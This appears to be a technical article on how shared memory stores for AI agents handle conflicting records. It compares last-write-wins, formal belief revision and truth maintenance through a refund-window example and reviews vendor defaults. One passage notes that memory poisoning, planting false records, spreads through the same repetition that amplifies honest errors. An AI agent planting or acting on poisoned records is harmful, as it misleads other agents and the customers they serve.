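# Revision and provenance rules for memory shared by AI agents

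## What shared agent memory is and how its records change

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task step by step, calling tools such as a web browser or a company database. The model works from its context, the text it is currently processing, and by default that text disappears when the session ends. Agent memory is a store outside the model that keeps information for later sessions, such as a customer's preferences, the conventions of a codebase, or a decision somebody made last week. Each item in the store is a record. A shared store is one that more than one agent can read and write.

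Companies already sell shared memory for agents. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a store whose records are text files in a folder. Agents in different sessions read and write these files with the same tools they use for any other file. The agent company Letta offers something smaller, a block of text that several agents share. According to Letta's *Shared memory*, when one agent edits the block, all the others see the change immediately. Sooner or later, two records in such a store will conflict. Somebody then has to decide whether the later evidence should replace the earlier record, which is hard to do well unless the store has kept each record's provenance: who wrote it, when, from what source, and from which other records.

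### From observation to record

For example, a shop might use agents to answer customers. On Monday, one agent opens a web page about returns and saves a single statement from it, rather than the whole page, as record r1: "the refund window is 30 days". Developers call this step extraction, and it often happens in the background. According to AWS, a background process in Amazon's AgentCore Memory extracts information from the raw conversation, then consolidates it with what is already in memory.

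Later that day, a second agent gets a question about order 841. In a step called retrieval, the memory system searches the store for relevant records, usually by closeness of meaning rather than exact match, and adds them to the model's context. The model uses the retrieved "30 days" and the details of the order to write r2, "order 841, bought 20 days ago, can be refunded". Record r2 is called a derived record because it is based on another record.

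Memory stores fill up, so many systems also condense them. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and memory stores, extracts patterns and restructures the memory. It can make the changes automatically or wait for a person to look at them first. In the shop, a similar process writes r3, a summary that repeats both r1 and r2.

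Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 12 memory systems on 11 datasets in *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* and found that each layer of compression, summarising or fact extraction lost information. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, reports that provenance is usually lost first, because a summary combines many sourced episodes into one statement without a source. For example, r3 gives the 30 days but leaves out the web page. r3 may also crowd out better evidence later, since an old summary can match a query more strongly than a fresh observation does.

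Ding and colleagues divide the path from observation to action into six stages: observe, write, validate, organise, retrieve and act. Of the 435 works, 269 dealt with retrieval and 200 with writing, but only 87 dealt with validation, most of them implicitly. In a typical system, then, r1 passes from the web page to the store to the customer without anyone checking whether the page was right.

### What sharing adds

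An agent can save a false fact in private memory too, but when memory is shared, other agents can act on it. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for writing to shared memory, describes the problem as "one agent's write becomes another agent's premise". The other agent then acts on that premise, and nobody can take back the resulting refund, booking or email. Order 841 comes from the paper's running example. *From Spark to Fire* (2026), a study of how errors spread among cooperating agents, counts an agent as having adopted an error only when its output relies on the error, not when it merely repeats it. By that test, the second agent has adopted r1. Yet r2 looks correct on its own, because 20 is less than 30 and the conclusion follows.

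Agents that read r1 later see only its one sentence, not the web page it came from. They can't tell whether the page was three years old or belonged to a reseller, which the first agent could have noticed.

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also from the group behind MemTX, measures how readily a model repeats what a shared store holds. Six agents, all running on the same model, worked over one store for six rounds. The same model then acted as a reader and answered questions from the store alone. When the store held a false belief and nothing that contradicted it, the reader asserted that belief in 97 to 99% of the probes, both for three small open models (Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B) and for Claude Opus 5. This shows that a stronger model offers little protection when the only source is a wrong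 record. It is not evidence that the models are unusually gullible, because they had nothing else to go on.

The same study identifies a second problem, specific to shared memory. When an agent restates a belief it retrieved, it adds agreement but no new evidence, so a false record can gain majority support. This can happen without an attacker, but memory poisoning, the planting of false or harmful records, works through the same process.

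### Corrections and updates

On Wednesday an agent reads the signed refund policy and writes r4, "the window is 14 days", which conflicts with r1. If the window was 14 days all along and the web page was wrong, the change to the store is a correction, because r1 was false when the agent wrote it. If the company instead shortened the window between Monday and Wednesday, r1 was true when written and the change is an update.

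The database theorists Katsuno and Mendelzon made this distinction central in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1991, reprinted 1992). They used "update" for bringing a knowledge base into line with a changed world and "revision" for taking in new information about a static one. Their example of an update is "increase Joe's salary by 5%", where the salary on file was correct before the raise. Researchers at the time mostly started from the rules for rational belief change published by Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson in 1985. Katsuno and Mendelzon showed that those rules need drastic modification to describe updates.

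Let *b* be the set of situations that an agent considers possible. In *Reasoning about Action and Change*, a textbook treatment by Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), an observation *o* shrinks this set to *b* ∩ *S*(*o*), where *S*(*o*) contains the situations compatible with *o*. An event in the world instead replaces each situation *s* in *b* with the set *R*(*s*) of situations that can follow from it, and the agent's new set is the union of these sets.

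Suppose the agent thinks the window is either 30 or 14 days, so *b* = {30, 14}. If it reads a reliable statement that the window is 14 days, it rules out 30, which leaves {14}. If it instead learns that the company has cut the window to 14 days, both possibilities become 14, and the result is again {14}. A store that keeps only the current value therefore doesn't show which of the two happened. Now suppose the agent was certain of 30 days, so *b* = {30}. The company's change still gives {14}, but the statement leaves the empty set, which is a contradiction, so the agent has to give up something it believed. Belief revision, the formal study of how beliefs should change when new information arrives, is largely about what to give up.

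Whether r4 is a correction or an update matters to the shop. Suppose an agent relied on r2 and paid the refund on Tuesday. If r4 is a correction, r2 was false from the start, the payment was a mistake, and someone should look for other refunds based on r1. If r4 is an update, the refund was correct and r1 is still true of Monday. In that case, whether a customer who asks on Thursday about an order like 841 can get a refund depends on whether the new window covers purchases made before the change, and r4's wording leaves that unclear.

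Friedman and Halpern illustrate the same distinction with a furniture database in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*. The database has Table 7 in Office 1, and a new entry puts it in Office 2. Either someone moved the table or the old entry was false. They also prove that update always explains a surprise by a recent change. A memory store that treats every new value as an update would therefore date the 14-day window from Wednesday and leave Tuesday's refunds unchecked.

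Friedman and Halpern argue that much of the difference depends on how the statements are worded. "The window is 30 days" can be true on Monday and false on Wednesday, while the truth of "On Monday the window was 30 days" never changes. Once records carry dates, an update no longer contradicts the earlier record, because the two describe different days. Records conflict only if they give incompatible information about the same day. This approach seems right for agent memory and is easy to implement. It also exposes a flaw in r2, whose "bought 20 days ago" was false by Tuesday morning even though nobody had changed the order.

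Dates don't make every case clear-cut. Boutilier (1995), in *Generalized Update*, objected that routine belief change involves elements of both kinds. For example, the company may have cut its window last year without updating the web page. The world did change, but r1 was already false when the agent wrote it on Monday. Changing r1 is therefore a correction, because the test is whether the record was true when it was written.

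### What can happen to the old record

Superseding r1 marks it as replaced by r4 but keeps it in the store. This suits an update, where the old value is still true of its own period. Retracting r1 withdraws it so that agents no longer treat it as true, which suits a correction. Quarantining a record keeps it out of ordinary use until somebody has checked it. Deleting a record removes it from the store. In MemTX, Li and colleagues define the first three as formal states of a record. A superseded record has been replaced by a newer value, a quarantined one has failed a check but may pass a later one, and a revoked one (their word for retracted) is never restored.

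Deleting a record often leaves its earlier versions in place. In Anthropic's store, every change creates a version that nobody can edit, and the store generally keeps that version for 30 days after the change, even if the record is deleted. A separate operation, redaction, removes the content of an old version but keeps the entry showing who changed what and when. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the audit log also identifies the agent and session that a record came from. This is only part of the record's provenance, and r1 mentions the web page only if the agent chose to include it in the file.

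Whatever happens to r1, a person or program still has to deal with r2 and r3. In MemTX, retracting r1 would also revoke r2 and quarantine r3 if the store had recorded that both came from r1. But Ding and colleagues found that systems that supersede a fact rarely re-examine the summaries, skills and commitments that agents derived from the old value, so the store can contain both the corrected fact and stale conclusions based on the old one.

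### What "verified" can mean

People call a record verified after quite different kinds of checks. A tool result shows what a system returned when the agent queried it, and is only as reliable as that system's data. An official document shows what an organisation has committed to, provided it is the version in force. For a record about software, the check may be a passed test, which covers only the inputs tried and the version of the code that ran. The value of a person's confirmation depends on who the person is. For example, a customer can confirm a delivery address but not the length of the refund window.

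Verification should at least check something outside the store, as all of these do. r3 agrees with r1 because a program copied it from r1, so r3 verifies nothing. A log showing that r1 led to a refund doesn't verify r1 either. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish evidence that supports a conclusion from information that merely influenced it, and point out that a false memory can cause an action without supporting any conclusion. *MemTxn* (2026), a different proposal from MemTX, points out that a retrieval system can also select records for relevance and recency without requiring a source to support their values.

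Every check applies only to the date on which it was made. The signed policy confirms "14 days" as of Wednesday, but if the company changes the policy on Friday, r4 becomes outdated even though nobody made an error. Li and colleagues therefore give MemTX separate checks for evidence and time. A record passes the evidence check if the writer's stated confidence is at least 0.6 or the authority weight of its source is at least 0.9. It passes the time check if the current time falls within the record's stated validity period. A confident writer can pass the evidence check even when wrong, and Li and colleagues describe it as only the line of defence that uses the fewest resources. A record that reads "14 days, according to the signed policy, read on Wednesday" is much more useful to a later agent than one that reads "14 days (verified)".

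### The refund example

On Thursday, an agent that read the web page on Monday writes down what it found. Its record, r5, reads "30 days". The error is not malicious. MemTX describes a stale write that arrives after a correction and silently overrides it as a standard failure of shared stores. The store now holds five records.

| Record | Written | Content | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | Monday | "the refund window is 30 days" | web page, read on Monday |
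| r2 | Monday | "order 841, bought 20 days ago, can be refunded" | r1 and the order details |
| r3 | Monday | summary repeating r1 and r2 | r1 and r2 |
| r4 | Wednesday | "the window is 14 days" | signed policy, read on Wednesday |
| r5 | Thursday | "30 days" | web page, read on Monday |

The newest record is based on some of the oldest evidence. Four of the five records contain or depend on the 30-day figure, and all four trace back to one web page. An agent that has to answer a customer on Thursday afternoon needs to know which record to accept, and there are four possible answers.

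- The newest record prevails, a rule that programmers call last write wins, so r5 stands and the window is 30 days again.
- The recorded reasons decide, as in a truth maintenance system (a program that withdraws beliefs whose reasons fail), so once somebody marks the web page as wrong, r1 and r5 fall, r2 and r3 fall with them, and r4 stands.
- The credibility of the source decides, so r4 stands because a signed policy outranks a web page, whatever order the agents wrote in.
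- Nothing counts until somebody has checked it, so r1 and r5 stay out of use and r4 stands only once a check has confirmed that the signed policy is genuine and in force.

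## Let the newest record prevail

Last write wins needs only one piece of provenance, the time an agent wrote each record. The rule works well in ordinary cases, but on Thursday it picks the wrong record, r5, which is an awkward case.

### Why recency is a good default

Much of what agents store changes over time. Mem0, a company that sells memory for agents, gives a customer's contract tier and a patient's current medications as examples. These changes are updates, so an agent should act on the newer record. It's an open question how many conflicts in real stores are updates rather than corrections, but probably most are, at least where the records concern people.

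The rule suits preferences best, because a customer's latest statement more or less settles what the customer wants. In *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents*, Park (2026) suggests choosing between records of a preference by recency, and between records of a fact, such as the port a service runs on, by how much evidence supports each one.

The rule also takes little computation, far less than comparing meanings, since a program only has to compare two timestamps. Until April 2026, Mem0 used one call to a language model to extract facts from a conversation and another to reconcile them with the facts already in memory. According to Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), dropping the reconciliation step cut extraction time roughly in half. The rule is also predictable, because anyone who knows the timestamps can work out which record will stand, whereas a model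 that merges two records may do it differently each time.

Finally, this rule keeps old errors from becoming entrenched. A wrong record lasts only until an agent writes a correct one on the same matter, and the new record doesn't need a higher rank or more votes than the old one. Rules that favor popular records lack this advantage. Mem0's *Highlights* describes an optional feature, off by default, that multiplies a record's search score by a factor of 0.3 to 1.5, depending on how recently searches have returned it. Every search that returns the record refreshes its retrieval history. With this feature on, each question about refunds would help keep r1 near the top of the results.

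On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, last write wins even ties with Bayesian updating, a much more elaborate method.

### The theory of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson

The AGM theory, which Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published in 1985, also gives priority to the newest information. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences *K* that contains everything that follows from it, so *K* = Cn(*K*), where Cn(*X*) is the set of logical consequences of *X*. No real agent draws every consequence of its beliefs, but the idealisation keeps the logic simple.

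An agent can change *K* in three ways. Expansion, written *K* + *p*, adds the sentence *p* and removes nothing, so *K* + *p* = Cn(*K* ∪ {*p*}). Contraction, *K* ÷ *p*, removes *p* and enough other sentences that *p* no longer follows from the rest. Revision, *K* ∗ *p*, adds *p* and removes whatever would contradict it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), last revised in July 2026, gives six basic postulates for revision, in which ¬*p* means "not *p*".

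| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | *K* ∗ *p* = Cn(*K* ∗ *p*) | The new set contains everything that follows from it. |
| Success | *p* ∈ *K* ∗ *p* | The agent believes the new sentence. |
| Inclusion | *K* ∗ *p* ⊆ *K* + *p* | The agent adds nothing beyond the new sentence and what follows from it together with the old beliefs. |
| Vacuity | If ¬*p* ∉ *K*, then *K* ∗ *p* = *K* + *p* | If the new sentence contradicts nothing, the agent adds it and gives up nothing. |
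| Consistency | *K* ∗ *p* is consistent if *p* is consistent | The new set is free of contradictions unless the new sentence contradicts itself. |
| Extensionality | If (*p* ↔ *q*) ∈ Cn(∅), then *K* ∗ *p* = *K* ∗ *q* | Logically equivalent sentences have the same effect. |

Success is the formal version of last write wins. Under it, the agent ends up believing *p*, whatever *p* is and wherever it came from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the most controversial of the six. It seems more natural given Alchourrón and Makinson's earlier work on changes in legal codes. A new law prevails over an old one because the legislature has passed it, but a web page has no such authority over a shop's refund window.

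The Levi identity, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, builds revision out of the other two operations:

*K* ∗ *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*

To accept "the window is 14 days", an agent first removes whatever implies that the window is not 14 days, and then adds the new sentence. Theorists usually want the removal to follow a principle of minimal change, which means giving up beliefs only when necessary, and as few as possible. The six postulates enforce this only weakly. Vacuity preserves old beliefs when nothing conflicts with the new sentence, but when something does, the postulates permit an agent to forget everything except the new sentence and its consequences. A shop that learned of its 14-day window could also forget every delivery address and still satisfy all six. Last write wins replaces one record and leaves the others alone, so it keeps more old beliefs than AGM requires.

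### Which older belief has to go

Suppose the signed policy has been in force for months, so that r4 is a correction. On Monday the first agent held two beliefs that together imply a 30-day window:

- *m*: the web page gives 30 days.
- *c*: if the web page gives 30 days, the window is 30 days.

On Wednesday, record *p*, "the window is 14 days", arrives. Since the shop has only one window, *m* and *c* together imply ¬*p*. By the Levi identity, the agent must first weaken its beliefs until they no longer imply ¬*p*. The largest subsets of {*m*, *c*} that don't imply ¬*p* are {*m*} and {*c*}, which AGM calls remainders. A selection function picks the best remainders, and the agent keeps only the beliefs common to all the chosen remainders.

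If the function picks {*m*}, the agent still believes that the page gives 30 days and concludes that the page is wrong. If it picks {*c*}, the agent still trusts the page and concludes that somebody misread it. If it picks both sets, the agent gives up both beliefs because the sets share no members. All three outcomes satisfy the postulates, but they affect the shop differently. Everything else that agents copied from the page is suspect if the page is wrong, but may be fine if somebody misread it.

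Gärdenfors proposed settling such choices by ranking beliefs according to their "epistemic entrenchment", which is roughly how useful each belief is in inquiry and decision-making. The agent gives up the least entrenched beliefs first. But the ranking applies only to the old beliefs, because the success postulate guarantees that the new one is accepted.

What happens to r2 ("order 841 can be refunded") depends on how the store represents it. We can adapt an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy about two people, Abe and Bob. One store, like Abe, holds "the window is 30 days" and "order 841 can be refunded" as separate facts. The other, like Bob, holds "the window is 30 days" and "order 841 can be refunded if and only if the window is 30 days". Both stores imply the same conclusions at first. After each is updated with the information that the window is not 30 days, the first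 still implies that order 841 can be refunded, while the second implies that it can't. The shop's store holds r2 as a separate fact, as the first store does, so nothing in r2's content gives an agent a reason to drop it.

### Revising more than once

The AGM postulates cover a single revision, but a store goes through thousands. In 1997 Darwiche and Pearl added four postulates for revising by *p* and then by *q*. The symbol ⊢ means "implies" and ⊬ means "does not imply".

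- DP1: if *q* ⊢ *p*, then (*K* ∗ *p*) ∗ *q* = *K* ∗ *q*. If the later sentence implies the earlier one, learning the earlier one first makes no difference.
- DP2: if *q* ⊢ ¬*p*, then (*K* ∗ *p*) ∗ *q* = *K* ∗ *q*. If the later sentence contradicts the earlier one, learning the earlier one first makes no difference either.
- DP3: if *K* ∗ *q* ⊢ *p*, then (*K* ∗ *p*) ∗ *q* ⊢ *p*. If learning *q* alone would leave the agent believing *p*, learning *p* beforehand does not undo that.
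- DP4: if *K* ∗ *q* ⊬ ¬*p*, then (*K* ∗ *p*) ∗ *q* ⊬ ¬*p*. If learning *q* alone would not make the agent reject *p*, learning *p* beforehand does not change that.

The idea behind them is that an agent ranks possible situations by plausibility. Learning *p* can move the situations where *p* is true up or down relative to those where it is false, but shouldn't reorder the situations within either group.

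In the refund example, let *K* be the shop's beliefs after Monday, including the 30-day window. Let *p* be r4's "14 days" and *q* be r5's "30 days". Since *q* contradicts *p*, DP2 gives (*K* ∗ *p*) ∗ *q* = *K* ∗ *q*. Since *K* already contains *q*, Vacuity gives *K* ∗ *q* = *K*. On Thursday the shop therefore believes exactly what it believed on Monday, and reading the signed policy has had no lasting effect.

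Adding the source to r4 doesn't necessarily help. If the agent enters "the signed policy gives 14 days and the window is 14 days" as one sentence, r5 contradicts it, and DP2 removes both halves, including the true report of what the policy says. If the agent enters the report and the conclusion separately, it can keep the report, because a 30-day window doesn't logically rule out a policy document that gives 14. This is a good reason to store what an agent observed separately from what it concluded.

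### Kumiho's version of the postulates

Park's paper describes Kumiho, a memory system that stores records in a graph. Park writes that no earlier work had connected AGM to the design of agent memory. Each matter, such as the refund window, is an item with a series of revisions, which nobody can edit. A movable tag marks one revision of each item as current, and the contents of all the tagged revisions make up the store's beliefs.

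To revise a belief, Kumiho creates a new revision, links it to the old one with a "supersedes" edge and moves the tag to the new one. In the shop, r1 would be the first revision of the refund window and r4 the second. Then r5 would become the third and take the tag. Agents can look up which revision had the tag at any past moment, and an operator can move the tag back.

Park offers proofs of every basic postulate except Closure, which doesn't apply because Kumiho stores a finite list of facts rather than everything that follows from them. Park also offers proofs of Relevance and Core-Retainment, two postulates from the belief revision theorist Hansson that are meant to stop an agent from discarding beliefs unrelated to the one it retracted. Two supplementary AGM postulates about learning "*p* and *q*" together remain open. Park likens the chain of superseded revisions to the Darwiche-Pearl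 framework but does not prove that it satisfies the framework's four postulates.

Kumiho deliberately violates Recovery, the AGM postulate that an agent that retracts a belief and then adds it back should regain everything it lost (*K* ⊆ (*K* ÷ *p*) + *p*). Violating it seems right. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, somebody reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source later reports that she had a child. The reader should accept this without again believing that she had both a son and a daughter, since those details still come only from the novel.

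The proofs are less secure than the list of postulates suggests. The argument for Consistency treats each stored fact as independent and unable to contradict any other. "Refund window: 30 days" and "refund window: 14 days" are therefore compatible, because the logic has no rule limiting the shop to one window. If one agent files its record under "refund window" and another under "returns policy", both records can be current and the store still counts as consistent. Park acknowledges that agents choose the item names and that the logic can't express a limit of one active value per topic.

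The same assumption is also a problem for Vacuity, which requires the store to keep both windows if they don't contradict each other. Kumiho instead moves the tag and drops the old window from its beliefs. In Park's worked example, a client's preference for "warm tones" also disappears when "cool tones" arrives, although the logic treats them as independent. If the two windows do contradict each other, Consistency holds only when no other current record conflicts with the new one, and an agent has to find any conflicting records itself.

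The arguments for Relevance and Core-Retainment also have a gap. When a revision contains several facts, retracting one removes them all. Park concedes that the other facts don't help to imply the retracted one, but treats being stored together as enough of a connection. The postulates require more. Storing one fact per revision, which Kumiho supports, avoids the problem.

Kumiho passed all 49 scenarios in an automated test suite, including ten rapid revisions of the same item. This shows that the software does what the definitions require in those cases. Neither these tests nor flawless proofs could show that the stored beliefs are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that belief revision theory focuses on consistency rather than truth. Kumiho satisfies Success whether r4 or r5 takes the tag.

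Even after a correct revision, a search may rank the outdated record above the new one. Park recorded a user's favourite colour as blue and, two days later, as black. A search for "favorite color" returned both, with a score of 4.70 for blue and 3.27 for black. The agent was instructed to prefer the most recently created record when two conflict, so in practice the formal revision system relied on a language model to apply a last-write-wins rule.

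### What products do by default

Few products follow last write wins strictly, and their rules change quickly. *Mem0* (2025) reported a 26% relative improvement over OpenAI's memory, as graded by a language model, using an older design in which a model could add, update or delete records. Since April 2026, the model can only add them. According to Mem0's migration guide, *Platform*, nothing is overwritten or deleted during extraction, and the search ranking has to put current information first. The company said it made the change because overwriting and deleting sometimes destroyed information that mattered later. Developers can still change a record by hand, which Mem0's *Keep Memories Accurate with Update* recommends for bringing in corrections from a customer database. Some of Mem0's plugins for coding agents also merge duplicates and delete stale records.

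Letta offers three operations for editing shared blocks, and only the full rewrite lets the last write win. Letta warns that updates will be lost if several agents rewrite a block at the same time, and suggests making one agent responsible for heavy edits. By default, LangMem, a memory library from LangChain, lets a model update contradicted records but not delete them. Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* describes a service that combines new facts with the existing memory and keeps snapshots of earlier states. Microsoft applies recency to update requests. An update to a Foundry memory store waits five minutes by default, and a newer request in that time cancels it and restarts the wait.

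| Service | Default when new information conflicts with a record | What remains of the old record |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0, hosted | Adds the new record and leaves the choice to search ranking, which takes account of time | The whole record, with an end date if the service detects a change of state |
| Mem0, open source | Adds the new record and leaves the choice to search ranking | The whole record |
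| Letta, shared blocks | Inserting adds text, replacing fails if the target text has changed, and a full rewrite follows last write wins | Everything after an insertion, but only what the agent chose to keep after a rewrite |
| LangChain, LangMem | A model may update the old record but not delete it | The record, with new content |
| Google Cloud, Memory Bank | Consolidates the new fact with the existing memory | Earlier revisions |
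| Anthropic, memory stores | The agent that edits the text file decides | Earlier versions, generally for 30 days |

Most of these services keep the old information somewhere, which makes mistakes easier to repair, but an agent still needs a way to decide which record to believe. Mem0's results suggest that updates are much easier to handle than contradictions. After the April redesign, its score for knowledge updates on the benchmark LongMemEval rose from 79.5 to 93.6, though the company changed retrieval at the same time, so the gain may not be due to the end of overwriting. On BEAM, a benchmark with far longer histories, Mem0 scored 65.0 for knowledge updates at one million tokens (the word fragments that models process) but only 35.7 for resolving contradictions, its lowest score in the ten categories.

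Mem0 also stores an agent's statements with the same weight as a user's. This helps an assistant remember that it booked a flight, but in a shared store, an agent's mistaken inference carries as much weight as a customer's own words.

### Newest by which clock?

Sorting the three records about the window by when they were written gives the order r1, r4, r5, so the stale r5 prevails. If they are sorted by time of observation instead, r4 prevails, because r1 and r5 both date from Monday. Observation time is the better choice here, since r5 contains no new information.

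A store can sort observations by date only if it has their dates, and r5 contains only the words "30 days". Some systems, such as Graphiti, keep separate dates for facts and for writes. In Mem0's hosted service, a model reads each new record with the original conversation and its date, then estimates when the fact held. Records about the same changing fact share a key, and when a new state replaces an old one, the service gives the old one an end date. If nothing in Thursday's conversation mentions Monday, the service would probably date r5 to Thursday and give r4 an end date. Mem0 plans to flag records whose time periods contradict each other instead of silently choosing one, which would help in this case.

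Sorting by observation time also fails if the evidence is bad. Suppose an agent reopens the same outdated web page on Friday and writes "30 days, read on Friday". This is now both the newest observation and the newest record, but it is still wrong.

Monday's agent wrote r5 even though a colleague had already read the policy, because agents that share a store don't automatically share beliefs. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems* (Thielscher and Son, 2026) extends AGM to groups in which each agent has beliefs about the world and about the others' beliefs. In this model, adding a belief to one agent doesn't change the other agents' beliefs about the world. Monday's agent has seen only the web page, so "30 days" is a reasonable conclusion. The problem arises when the store treats that conclusion as new information that every agent must accept.

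The main objection to this approach is that Success presupposes that the input deserves acceptance. A single careful reasoner might check this before revising, but nothing guarantees that every writer to a shared store has done so. Logicians have developed versions of revision without Success. In Makinson's screened revision, the agent protects a set of core beliefs and rejects any input that conflicts with them. In credibility-limited revision, the agent revises by *p* only if *p* belongs to a set *C* of credible sentences, and otherwise leaves *K* unchanged. The shop could put "14 days" in its core or leave "30 days" out of *C*, and either choice would block r5. But somebody would still have to decide what belongs in the core or in *C*, and a record's date is little help with that.

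r2 also prevails under either clock, because no later record concerns order 841. An agent that looks up the order on Thursday will therefore read that the customer can have a refund.

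## Record the reasons and withdraw what depended on them

Record r2 survives because the store holds a conclusion about order 841 but not the reason for it. In 1979 Jon Doyle published the design of a truth maintenance system, which also stores the reasons and withdraws a conclusion once its last reason fails, however recent the conclusion is.

### Doyle's system

The design splits the work between two programs. A problem solver draws conclusions and passes each inference to the truth maintenance system, which computes what to believe given all the inferences so far. The truth maintenance system does not interpret the statements, so it treats "30 days" and "14 days" as unrelated labels until the problem solver declares them incompatible.

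In *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992), each statement is a node that is either in (believed) or out (not believed). Each reason, or justification, has the form (*I*, *O*, *c*), where *I* and *O* are lists of nodes and *c* is the conclusion. The program must mark *c* as in whenever every node in *I* is in and every node in *O* is out. If both lists are empty, *c* is a premise and needs no support. The list *O* lets an agent believe something by default, for example by trusting a web page unless there is evidence against it.

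In the refund example, the premises are *w*, "the web page gives 30 days"; *s*, "the signed policy gives 14 days"; and *o*, the details of order 841. Let *x* be "the web page is wrong", which has no reason yet and so is out.

| Record | Reason | In words |
|---|---|---|
| r1, "30 days" | ({*w*}, {*x*}, r1) | The page gives 30 days, and nothing shows that the page is wrong. |
| r2, refund for order 841 | ({r1, *o*}, {}, r2) | The window is 30 days, and the order is 20 days old. |
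| r3, summary | ({r1, r2}, {}, r3) | It repeats r1 and r2. |
| r4, "14 days" | ({*s*}, {}, r4) | The signed policy gives 14 days. |
| r5, "30 days" | ({*w*}, {*x*}, r5) | Same as r1. |

At first all five records are in. Then somebody compares the page with the policy and enters *x* as a premise. r1 and r5 lose their only reason and go out, r2 goes out because it depended on r1, and r3 because it depended on both. r4 stays in. So does *w*, since the page does give 30 days.

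Being out is different from being false. Once r2 is out, the shop has no reason to think order 841 qualifies for a refund. To conclude that it doesn't qualify, an agent has to compare the order's age with the 14-day window, which is a new inference with its own reason.

Suppose a manager had also approved the refund in writing. r2 then has a second reason, ({*waiver*, *o*}, {}, r2), and stays in when r1 goes out. The summary r3 still goes out even though half of it remains correct, which is a good reason for each record to hold only one statement. If the policy document proves to be a forgery and somebody removes *x*, r1, r3 and r5 come back in without any agent having to derive them again.

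The system also bans circular support. Suppose an agent reads the summary on Tuesday and enters it as a further reason for r1, so that r1 and r3 support each other. Even after *x* comes in, each record still has a reason whose listed nodes are all in, so the rule above would allow both to stay. Doyle therefore also requires every believed node to have a chain of valid reasons that leads back to premises or defaults without passing through the node itself. Neither r1 nor r3 has such a chain once *x* is in, so both go out. This condition may be the most useful part of the design for a shared store, where agents constantly restate what they have retrieved.

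The program doesn't yet treat r1 and r4 as conflicting. If the problem solver declares that they conflict, a procedure called dependency-directed backtracking traces both records to the default assumptions behind them, picks one of those assumptions and defeats it by giving a node in its *O* list a new reason. In the shop, r1 rests on a default and r4 doesn't, so the program brings in *x* and withdraws r1, the record from the page.

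But the program favours the policy only because of how an agent happened to word its reason. If the agent had recorded "14 days, unless a newer policy exists", the program would have had two defaults to choose from. The reasons show what follows from the page and from the policy, but not which deserves more trust. In a later paper on planning, Doyle himself criticised traditional reason maintenance for choosing revisions arbitrarily.

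Some developers now use the name "truth maintenance" for much simpler rules. *NeuSymMS* (Sultan, Thuraisamy and Rajaratnam, 2026) describes an agent memory with a phase of that name, in which the latest value takes precedence by default when only one value can hold, as with a person's employer. The record format printed in the paper has no field for links between records, so a program that retracted r1 could not find r2.

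### Keeping rival views side by side

Doyle's system holds one set of beliefs at a time. A shop that hasn't settled whether the page or the policy is right has to pick one, and must switch back and forth to compare the two answers. De Kleer wanted to avoid this in *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986). He worked on programs that find faults in electronic circuits. These programs assume that each component works. When their predictions contradict a measurement, at least one assumption is wrong, and the program has to compare several explanations at once.

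In de Kleer's version, an environment is a set of assumptions. A node *n* holds in environment *E* if *n* follows from *E* together with the recorded justifications *J*, written *E*, *J* ⊢ *n*. If a contradiction follows from *E* and *J*, then *E* is a nogood, and the program never relies on that combination again. A consistent environment and everything that follows from it make up a context. The program gives each node a label that lists the smallest consistent environments in which the node holds, instead of marking it in or out.

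Let *A* be the assumption that the web page is right, *P* that the signed policy is in force, and *M* that the manager's waiver is genuine. Because the shop has only one window, {*A*, *P*} is a nogood. The labels are:

| Record | Holds if the shop assumes |
|---|---|
| r1, "30 days" | {*A*} |
| r2, refund for order 841 | {*A*} or {*M*} |
| r3, summary | {*A*} |
| r4, "14 days" | {*P*} |
| r5, "30 days" | {*A*} |

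r5 has the same label as r1, which exposes it as the same evidence again. The table also shows that the shop can pay the refund for order 841 before anyone settles the dispute. If the waiver is genuine, r2 holds both in the context {*A*, *M*}, where the window is 30 days, and in {*P*, *M*}, where it is 14. For another order of the same age without a waiver, the answer depends on whether *A* or *P* is true, so checking the policy is worth the effort. To test whether a record holds in a context, the program only has to see whether one of the environments in the label is a subset of the context's assumptions.

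The main drawback is the number of combinations. *n* assumptions can produce up to 2^*n* environments, more than a million for 20. The program stores only the smallest ones that matter, but labels can still become very long. De Kleer writes that the system suits tasks that need all the solutions and takes extra work when one would do. An agent that answers customers usually needs only one, so full labels for every record are probably excessive. Labeling only a few disputed sources would take little work, though, and would stop an agent from mixing the page's window with the policy's exceptions.

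### Several agents, each with its own beliefs

Both designs assume a single reasoner. *Distributed Truth Maintenance* (Bridgeland and Huhns, 1990) extended the idea to groups. Each agent runs its own truth maintenance system, shares some beliefs with other agents and keeps the rest private. An agent can hold a belief internally, because it has a valid reason of its own, or externally, because another agent asserted it. At least one agent that believes a shared statement must hold it internally.

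In the shop, Monday's agent holds r1 internally because it read the page, and the agent handling order 841 holds r1 externally. If Monday's agent learns that the page is wrong and drops r1, no agent holds r1 internally any more, so the other agent has to drop both r1 and r2. If such a change creates a conflict, the program first looks for a consistent set of beliefs within the agent where the change began. It brings in shared beliefs and other agents only if that fails.

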